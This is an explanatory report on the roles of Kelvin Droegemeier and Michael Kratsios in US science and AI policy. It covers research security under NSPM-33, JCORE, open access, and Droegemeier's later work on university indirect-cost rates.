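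Kratsios's signature does not prove that he still co-chaired the Select Committee. AIwire's *NSF, Federal Partners Update National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) lists OSTP as a co-chair that June but names no one, so Droegemeier could have taken the seat. Kratsios more likely kept it. The two had a similar arrangement on PCAST a year later. Droegemeier chaired the council, while Kratsios and his deputy, the computer scientist Lynne Parker, were the OSTP experts for its subcommittee on the Industries of the Future, according to PCAST's *Enhancing Multi-Sector Engagement in IotF Research and Innovation* (2020).

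Droegemeier told AIP that Kratsios had done "a phenomenal job of running OSTP from the early days". A director would be expected to praise a colleague who was preparing for a Senate hearing, but Droegemeier did more than he had to by crediting Kratsios with running the whole office.

Titles, signatures and public compliments cannot show how the two men worked together, whether Droegemeier changed or blocked any of the AI work, or which of them Trump listened to more. Two newspaper profiles of Droegemeier from 2019 do not help either, because they do not mention Kratsios. The Hill's *Staying ahead of the storm* placed Droegemeier "at the forefront" of federal work on AI, among other subjects, and the Washington Examiner's *‘Climate change is happening’* called him Trump's most senior science adviser.

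### The Senate hearing of January 2020

On 15 January 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the "Industries of the Future". Droegemeier had been promoting these industries for almost a year, but Kratsios testified for OSTP, alongside officials from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kratsios traced the policy back to a White House event in the summer of 2017, well before Droegemeier's nomination, and described four lines of work.

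- **Research:** the government should pay for work that companies have little or no commercial reason to do.
- **Workforce:** Americans would get AI skills through apprenticeships, retraining and better science education.
- **Light-touch regulation:** agencies should avoid burdensome rules and rules that come too early.
- **International engagement:** the US would work with countries that shared its values. In May 2019 it had joined other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in adopting principles for trustworthy AI.

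The White House had published the guidance on regulating AI as a draft for comment two days before the hearing. Under the draft, agencies would look for ways to reduce barriers to AI before they regulated it, and would consider fairness, transparency, safety and security whenever they acted.

Kratsios called all this a "proud record of achievement", but some of it was late. Trump's order had required the final guidance on regulation by August 2019, and even the draft came five months after that deadline. The request for public comments on federal data came in July 2019, about two months late. NIST published its plan for technical standards in August, the month it was due.

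Kratsios's four lines only partly match the three "pillars" in Droegemeier's first speech. Both men wanted the government to support research and remove barriers to it. But when Droegemeier talked about burdensome rules, he usually meant paperwork that keeps researchers from their work, whereas Kratsios meant rules for companies that develop or use AI. Diplomacy was one of Kratsios's main tasks. He told Statecraft that he had been "kind of our tech minister", travelling the world to persuade other governments to give up equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

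One hearing does not establish who was in charge, since the choice of witness may depend on who is available or whom the committee wants to question. A month later, Droegemeier defended the AI budget before the House science committee. The two hearings suggest that the two men divided the work by subject, with Kratsios speaking for technology policy and Droegemeier for research and its funding.

### What Droegemeier said about AI

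Droegemeier gave his fullest answers about the risks of AI before he took office. After his hearing in August 2018, several senators sent him written questions. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked whether he supported a national AI strategy, and he said yes. Young also asked about a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI. In *Response to Written Question Submitted by Chairman Thune to Dr. Kelvin Droegemeier*, Droegemeier offered to work with Young but did not endorse the bill.

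The Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2025) records that two Democrats asked about the risks more directly. Tom Udall of New Mexico asked what Droegemeier would do about bias and ethics. Droegemeier replied that OSTP could make trustworthiness and the reduction of bias priorities for every agency that studies or uses AI. He cited two efforts already under way, NSF's research on bias in algorithms and a DARPA programme to build AI that can explain its reasoning. On China, he warned about stolen technology and foreign researchers on highly sensitive projects.

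Gary Peters of Michigan asked how to make AI fairer and more transparent, especially in government. Droegemeier supported both aims for federal AI and wanted to encourage companies to consider the same principles. He also thought the government should get better at understanding the social effects of new technology without slowing innovation.

In these answers Droegemeier addressed real problems, but he offered research, consultation and encouragement instead of binding rules. He did not say that he opposed such rules. Whole sentences recur in his replies to Young, Udall and Peters, so he was probably working from a prepared text. The answers are therefore better evidence of the administration's position than of his own thinking.

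As director, Droegemeier talked mostly about competition and funding. At a House hearing in July 2019, Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, asked whether the US had fallen behind China in AI. Droegemeier said that America was "really the world leader in AI" and probably in quantum science too, Behrens reported. He doubted that Chinese spending figures were comparable, since an announced $10 billion might cover ten years. His caution was fair, but it wasn't evidence that the US was ahead. He also said that agencies should use AI to improve public services (Edwards, 2019, *Kelvin Droegemeier Talks AI, STEM at House Subcommittee Hearing*).

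In these appearances, he came closest to discussing the ethics of AI when he told The Hill that the main thing was "making sure our principles lead the world", but he did not spell out the principles. The appearances don't show that he was unconcerned about the risks, because Aderholt had asked about competition and both newspapers were more interested in Trump, storms and climate change.

### Kratsios's departure and return

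In July 2020 Kratsios became the Pentagon's acting undersecretary for research and engineering, where he oversaw DARPA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s science adviser pick pivots agenda’s focus away from climate* (2025). He kept some role in civilian AI policy, because the undersecretary had a seat on the Select Committee and DARPA was one of its co-chairs. At OSTP, Parker became the first director of the new National AI Initiative Office and stayed on under Biden.

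Kratsios left government after the 2020 election and joined Scale AI, an AI company in San Francisco. In December 2024 Trump chose him to be both OSTP director and Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (McKenzie, 2024, *Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D*). The Senate confirmed him as director in mid-March 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He still held both titles in July 2026, when he sent Trump a report on the future of American science (Kratsios, 2026, *A New Golden Age*).

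Even with the higher rank, Kratsios shared responsibility for AI policy. Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and named Sacks and Kratsios co-chairs of PCAST (AIP's *Week of Jan 27, 2025* (2025)), which Droegemeier had chaired alone. Kratsios told Statecraft that he, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, were jointly responsible for the national AI plan of July 2025.

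Kratsios's nomination revived the argument about whether the job needs a scientist. The Washington Examiner contrasted his bachelor's degree with Droegemeier's doctorate. Michael Lubell, a physicist at the City College of New York, called the choice "an utter disaster" and feared for climate science and biomedicine. Lane, who had criticised Kratsios's role in the first administration, now thought that his experience in management and science policy "could be more important than a Ph.D.", and noted that technology had become a much higher priority in the White House.

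Lane and Lubell were judging different parts of the job. Kratsios's record supports Lane's view that he could run an office and coordinate technology policy, but it offers little evidence of whether he would defend climate research or biomedicine. University and science groups were more hopeful than Lubell. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities was "enthusiastic", and the Federation of American Scientists said after Kratsios's Senate hearing that his record at OSTP gave it reason to expect a constructive relationship (FAS).

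Droegemeier again praised Kratsios, saying he had "a really good vision for things" and looked "through a geopolitical lens". He joked that getting to know Kratsios had made him want a degree in political science.

Kratsios has said less about Droegemeier. When Statecraft asked him in October 2025 how the two Trump administrations differed, he talked about how much more attention AI now received. Five cabinet secretaries had spoken at the launch of the AI plan, and Trump had given a half-hour speech. Droegemeier came up only because the interviewer mentioned his recent work with universities on how the government pays for research overhead. Kratsios said that "what Kelvin did" amounted to conceding that the existing system did not work, and that officials were considering the resulting recommendations.

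## Research security and the research environment

In his first speech as director, Droegemeier called for safer and less burdensome conditions for researchers. By April 2019 he was calling those conditions the "research environment". According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Summary of the 2019 White House Summit of the Joint Committee* (2019), he defined the term literally at a White House meeting that November, as anywhere formal research takes place, including a boat full of marine biologists or a remote telescope. But he usually meant what it is like to work in such places: how much paperwork researchers do, whether they behave honestly, whether colleagues harass them and whether anyone steals their work.

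On 6 May 2019 the NSTC, which Droegemeier chaired, set up the Joint Committee on the Research Environment (JCORE). Droegemeier did not want to add a seventh NSTC committee, so he brought together two existing ones and included the State Department, law enforcement and the security agencies. JCORE's four subcommittees, each with about two dozen officials, covered paperwork reduction, research rigor and integrity, harassment, and research security.

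### Shared values and the paperwork figure

Droegemeier linked the four tasks through values. He said researchers commit to a code of honesty, openness, mutual respect and accountability to taxpayers, while the country's values include free inquiry and reciprocity. Reciprocity means that Americans abroad should get the same access to laboratories that foreign visitors get in the United States. He thought the two sets of values were "basically intertwined". On this view, hiding a foreign salary breaks the same code as inventing data or harassing a student.

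This helped in practice because it made security a question of conduct, and Droegemeier could say of the rules that "it does not matter where you are from". Calling the values American was less helpful, since Droegemeier himself listed Australia, Canada, Germany and the UK as countries that shared them, and he accepted that researchers' values can differ from those of their governments. A Chinese chemist may be as committed to honest research as an American one. The values also conflict in practice, and listing them does not settle how much openness to give up for protection.

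For his claims about paperwork, Droegemeier relied on surveys by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and federal agencies that tries to simplify grant rules. He told AIP that compliance and other non-research work take up 42 to 44 percent of the time faculty spend on federally funded projects. In November he said, more loosely, that they take up 42 to 44 percent of the time of faculty who have federal money. A professor who spends half the week on a federal project would lose about a fifth of the week to this work under the first version and nearly half under the second.

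The figure also does not measure waste. Droegemeier wanted to keep the rules that protect human subjects, laboratory animals and people who handle dangerous materials, and he admitted he did not know what the right number was. But 44 percent struck him as "quite large", and the surveys had found little improvement in two decades.

### The argument for research security

Research security is easily confused with the older systems of classification, which keeps information secret from anyone without clearance, and export controls, which require a licence to send certain sensitive goods or technical knowledge abroad. Most university research is neither classified nor export-controlled, and the researchers intend to publish it. A biologist who secretly runs a second laboratory abroad, on a project that an American agency is already paying for, may break no secrecy or export law but has still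 misled the agency about money and time.

Dwyer, Ciocca Eller and Donohue, who worked at OSTP under Biden, defined research security in 2022 as guarding research against misappropriation that harms national or economic security, related breaches of integrity, and foreign government interference. The White House's January 2021 *National Security Presidential Memorandum* (NSPM-33) treats classification and export controls as separate tools, but includes export control training in some universities' security programmes.

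Droegemeier set out his case in OSTP's *Letter to the United States Research Community* (2019), dated 16 September. It began with the claim that some governments exploit America's open research to gain its benefits without the cost. In an opinion article for Fox News in mid-2020, he named China and wrote that an NIH investigation had led to 54 scientists resigning or losing their jobs, and that 93 percent of them had hidden Chinese funding. By September 2020, NIH had concerns about more than 200 scientists, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Recommended Practices for Strengthening the Security and Integrity* (2021).

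These cases are good evidence that the problem was real, but not of its size. The council admitted that its data were incomplete, yet said they suggested "widespread and systemic activity". The 93 percent figure covers only scientists whom NIH had already investigated, so it does not show how many researchers with Chinese ties broke the rules. Undisclosed funding also does not prove that anyone passed on valuable research.

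Droegemeier then argued that much of the exploitation came through hidden ties, especially foreign talent-recruitment programmes, in which a government pays scientists to move abroad or to work there part-time while keeping their American jobs. Some contracts require participants to conceal the arrangement or hand over unpublished data. In the letter, Droegemeier said that joining such a programme might still be acceptable, but he objected to undisclosed money and jobs, unapproved "shadow labs" abroad, and reviewers who leaked confidential grant applications. Disclosure forms would not stop the hackers among the council's own examples, who had broken into thousands of accounts at hundreds of research organisations.

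The last step in the argument was that disclosure could address the problem while keeping research open. An agency that knows about a scientist's other jobs and grants can spot double funding or too many commitments. A dishonest scientist can lie on the form, but the agency can then punish the lie. Droegemeier conceded to AIP that there would always be "bad actors", just as some drivers run stop signs. Disclosure is therefore a reasonable remedy for divided loyalties and careless reporting, but a weak one for deliberate theft.

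The administration used visa restrictions as well as disclosure. In the Fox News article, Droegemeier also praised Trump's recent proclamation denying visas to certain graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that supported China's military. That policy excluded people because of their affiliations, even if they disclosed them honestly.

### MD Anderson and the fear of general suspicion

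On the day AIP interviewed Droegemeier in April 2019, Science magazine reported on dismissals at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. According to the interviewer's summary, the centre had fired "a couple Chinese scientists" for violating policies, after NIH had taken action. The interviewer said many people feared that scientists of Chinese descent were under a "broad shadow of suspicion", and asked what Droegemeier would say to them.

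Droegemeier had discussed the issue at NIH the day before. He said that "some of the stuff is really happening", that foreign colleagues had been very important to American research, and that the country must not discriminate against them or discourage them from coming. He called it "a very tough problem" and said the answer was balance. He did not comment on the dismissals. One would need to know what the scientists had concealed, and whether the centre had treated others with similar undisclosed ties the same way, to judge the dismissals.

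Lane put the point more sharply at an event in November, telling Droegemeier that the administration's statements and actions were "frightening to many foreign-born students" and to Chinese Americans because nobody knew where they would lead (Ambrose, 2019, *White House Looks to Bolster 'American Values' in US Research*). Droegemeier replied that the security agencies in JCORE were not asking to "lock it all down". His reply was reassuring about the officials' intentions, but people could still fear how a university or an investigator would apply the rules.

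Droegemeier heard the same worry on his campus tour. At Stanford, John Etchemendy, co-director of an AI institute there, warned that concern about particular countries could lead to discrimination against people from them. Stanford University's *Preserving integrity and security in research* reports that Droegemeier answered that the research community should understand the benefits of international collaboration. Again, he did not say what would prevent discrimination.

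JCORE's work contained a better answer than he gave in person. Participants at the November summit advised the government to focus on specific behaviour, publish case studies and the number of actual cases, and consider a grace period in which researchers could correct their disclosures. Under the 2021 recommendations, protective measures should apply regardless of nationality or ethnicity. Even neutral rules would affect some groups more, since a scientist who trained in China is more likely to have Chinese ties to report. Clear definitions and a chance to correct honest mistakes would help that scientist more than general assurances.

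### Open access

Open access means that anyone can read research without paying. In 2019, federal policy based on a 2013 memo by Holdren required free access to the results of federally funded research within a year of publication. Droegemeier supported this policy but opposed Plan S, a mainly European scheme under which funders require open-access publication, because he thought the government should not tell researchers where to publish.

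Physics Today asked Droegemeier in May 2019 how open access fitted with research security. He said that if the country had to protect its assets and everything was open, "inherently there's a conflict there". He immediately added that "there doesn't have to be conflict" and that officials were working on how to balance the two. He did not name any kind of paper or data that should stay closed.

He probably conceded too much. Most of the thefts he described involved unpublished material, such as research proposals, ideas and confidential grant applications. A foreign laboratory can read a published article whether it is free or behind a subscription, so a year's delay protects very little. Open data is a harder case, because a large dataset can save a rival years of work. But JCORE's subcommittee on rigour wanted researchers to share data and methods so that others could check their results,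 and the summit participants agreed that science benefits from this.

### More disclosure and less paperwork

Universities mostly accepted the argument for security and asked for clearer rules. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities, which represents large research universities, told Aerospace America that OSTP's concerns were likely valid, although he did not know how common the abuses were. He said some universities would welcome a single set of disclosure rules. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, then Stanford's president, thought universities could deal with the threat without hindering collaboration. Droegemeier said presidents of major universities had told him about calls from old collaborators in China and did not know how to respond.

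More disclosure would normally mean more forms, which JCORE's paperwork subcommittee was supposed to reduce. OSTP's *Request for Information on the American Research Environment* (2019) asked the public how to balance disclosure against paperwork, and noted that the time faculty spent administering federal awards still seemed to be growing.

JCORE had some sensible ideas for easing the conflict. Agencies could use one common form. Each researcher could have a permanent digital identifier, linked to an online record of their jobs and grants, and use it to fill in applications automatically. Agencies could also ask for compliance documents only after reviewers had judged a proposal worth funding, which would spare unsuccessful applicants the work. These changes would reduce duplication, but the new security training, travel rules and annual updates would still take time.

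### The two documents of January 2021

Congress had strengthened the security subcommittee's position in the fiscal 2020 defence act, which required OSTP to set up a group to protect federally funded research, according to AAU. The subcommittee's recommended practices came out in January 2021. The White House issued NSPM-33 on 14 January, six days before Trump left office. NSPM-33 drew on the subcommittee's advice, and Droegemeier by then co-chaired JCORE and chaired the NSTC, so the memorandum was partly his work.

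| | Recommended practices | NSPM-33 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Universities, companies and research institutes | Federal agencies |
| Force | Voluntary | Agencies must comply and impose rules on those they fund |
| Who should disclose | Researchers, graduate students doing research and long-term visitors, whoever pays for their work | Lead researchers and key staff, scientists at federal laboratories, programme officers, peer reviewers and advisers |
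| What they disclose | Jobs, positions, all research support and foreign government programmes | The same, except that reviewers and advisers need not list other research support |
| Security programme | Advised for research organisations generally | Required where federal science funding exceeds $50 million a year |

The voluntary document covers more people. It also advises universities to appoint a research security officer, help staff review contracts with foreign talent programmes, and work with the local FBI office.

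Under NSPM-33, security programmes must cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, insider threats and, where relevant, export controls. Agencies must bar their own research staff from foreign talent programmes, with some exceptions. If someone breaks the disclosure rules, an agency can end the grant, remove the person from it or cut off future funding. The White House told agencies to standardise their forms as far as practicable and to let people correct inaccurate information. It also encouraged them to consider warning each other about a researcher before making a final decision, where due process and privacy law allowed. Such warnings could stop a dishonest applicant from moving to another agency, but they could also harm a researcher who had done nothing wrong.

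JCORE's other work had produced less by the end of the administration. The paperwork group did best, since two of its subjects, common forms and digital identifiers, became part of NSPM-33. The group on rigour discussed giving scientists more credit for repeating earlier studies and producing useful datasets, and asked for ideas on how to get negative results published. The harassment group collected good practice and asked how to protect people who complain. Droegemeier had called harassment "absolutely patently unacceptable". But when Miriam Goodman, a Stanford physiologist, asked whether harassment that kept someone from equipment or promising work should count as research misconduct, he said JCORE had not decided. Neither rigour nor harassment got a presidential memorandum like NSPM-33.

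### What happened to NSPM-33

The Biden administration kept the memorandum. Eric Lander, Biden's first OSTP director, said in *Clear Rules for Research Security and Researcher Responsibility* (Lander, 2021) that the previous administration had not had time to write guidance for agencies, and promised it within 90 days. He accepted that China and other governments were trying to steal research. He was more explicit than Droegemeier about prejudice, and said it should never be acceptable to target scientists for investigation because of their race or ethnicity. He also opposed "performative" measures, such as making scientists return honorary degrees from Chinese universities.

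The guidance came on 4 January 2022, about two months late, according to COGR, an association that advises research universities on federal rules. AAU's *Valuing Both Open Scientific Inquiry and National Security* called it encouraging. By August, officials had drafted common disclosure forms, and every federal science funding agency had agreed to move towards them, although agencies could still ask for more information. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 extended security training to individual grant applicants, including those at institutions below the $50 million threshold.

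Security programmes took longer. OSTP (2024) published its guidelines for them in July 2024, three and a half years after NSPM-33, although the memorandum had given agencies 12 months to require them. Universities had to make their cybersecurity "consistent with" a report by NIST. EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026) explains that the NIST report describes useful resources and practices but contains no set of requirements, so neither agencies nor universities could tell what counted as compliance.

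The Federal Demonstration Partnership, whose surveys had supplied Droegemeier's paperwork figure, developed a proposal with EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. Each university would write a cybersecurity plan, review it at least every three years and work out how to use a set of 14 controls. A federal interagency group included the proposal in its recommendations to OSTP. In late November 2026, nearly six years after NSPM-33, universities were still waiting for the final programme requirements.

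NIH began requiring training on how to disclose other research support in October 2025, and NASA made security training a condition of new proposals from August 2026, according to the University of Maine's *Training for Research Security*. Many universities had planned for a single deadline of July 2026 for their security programmes, but JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* warned that the date could fall much earlier or later. Droegemeier's coordination was meant to prevent such uneven deadlines. A university that wrongly certifies its programme may face audits, loss of funding or liability for false claims.

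The government has also moved beyond disclosure to restricting foreign ties. Under recent defence acts, a researcher who receives support from an institution on a Pentagon list can lose access to Pentagon funding. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, and that some cut ties to comply. Penn State's *Town hall discusses research security, global collaboration in a shifting world* (2026) reports that the university supports oversight of high-risk collaborations but has formally raised concerns about OMB's proposed new rules for federal grants.

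### Droegemeier and the cost of research since 2021

Droegemeier later joined the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as a professor of atmospheric science and an adviser to the chancellor. His most prominent work on research policy since leaving office has been on overhead, or "indirect costs". These are the costs of buildings, libraries, computer services and administration that a university cannot easily assign to one project. If a university's overhead rate is 50 percent, the government adds 50 cents to each eligible dollar of direct research costs.

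In February 2025 NIH tried to cap the indirect cost rate at 15 percent. Droegemeier had helped argue against a similar cap in 2017, but this time he thought explaining the existing system again would fail. He called Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, and began gathering university and research associations to design an alternative. Ten of them formed the Joint Associations Group that April, and Droegemeier recruited 26 experts, according to *Three Months on the Way to FAIR* in Issues in Science and Technology.

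The experts first offered two models. One set overhead rates by type of institution and type of research. The other listed support costs separately for each grant, with a fixed percentage for general expenses. Zhang (2025) reported in *Higher Ed Groups Propose New Indirect Cost Models* that the simpler model could not reflect every institution's circumstances, while the detailed one would take a lot of time and money to set up. After 176 institutions tested the models on their own figures, the group announced a compromise in July, the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. It gives Congress a more detailed account of spending than the old system did, but requires less detail than the experts' first drafts because institutions had complained about the work involved.

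Under the model, overhead becomes "essential research performance support". Droegemeier compared it to the electricity a restaurant needs to serve a steak. He had an institutional interest in the outcome, since Illinois had a negotiated rate of 58.6 percent and would have lost a lot of money under a 15 percent cap. But the group also included independent institutes and smaller universities, and its members had reason to fear the cap. One expert from an independent institute said the cap would force his institute to close.

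Courts blocked the caps at NIH and the Energy Department. In February 2026, the group thanked Congress for supporting overhead payments in its final spending bills and said the bills' language would help it advance the FAIR model that year, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges.
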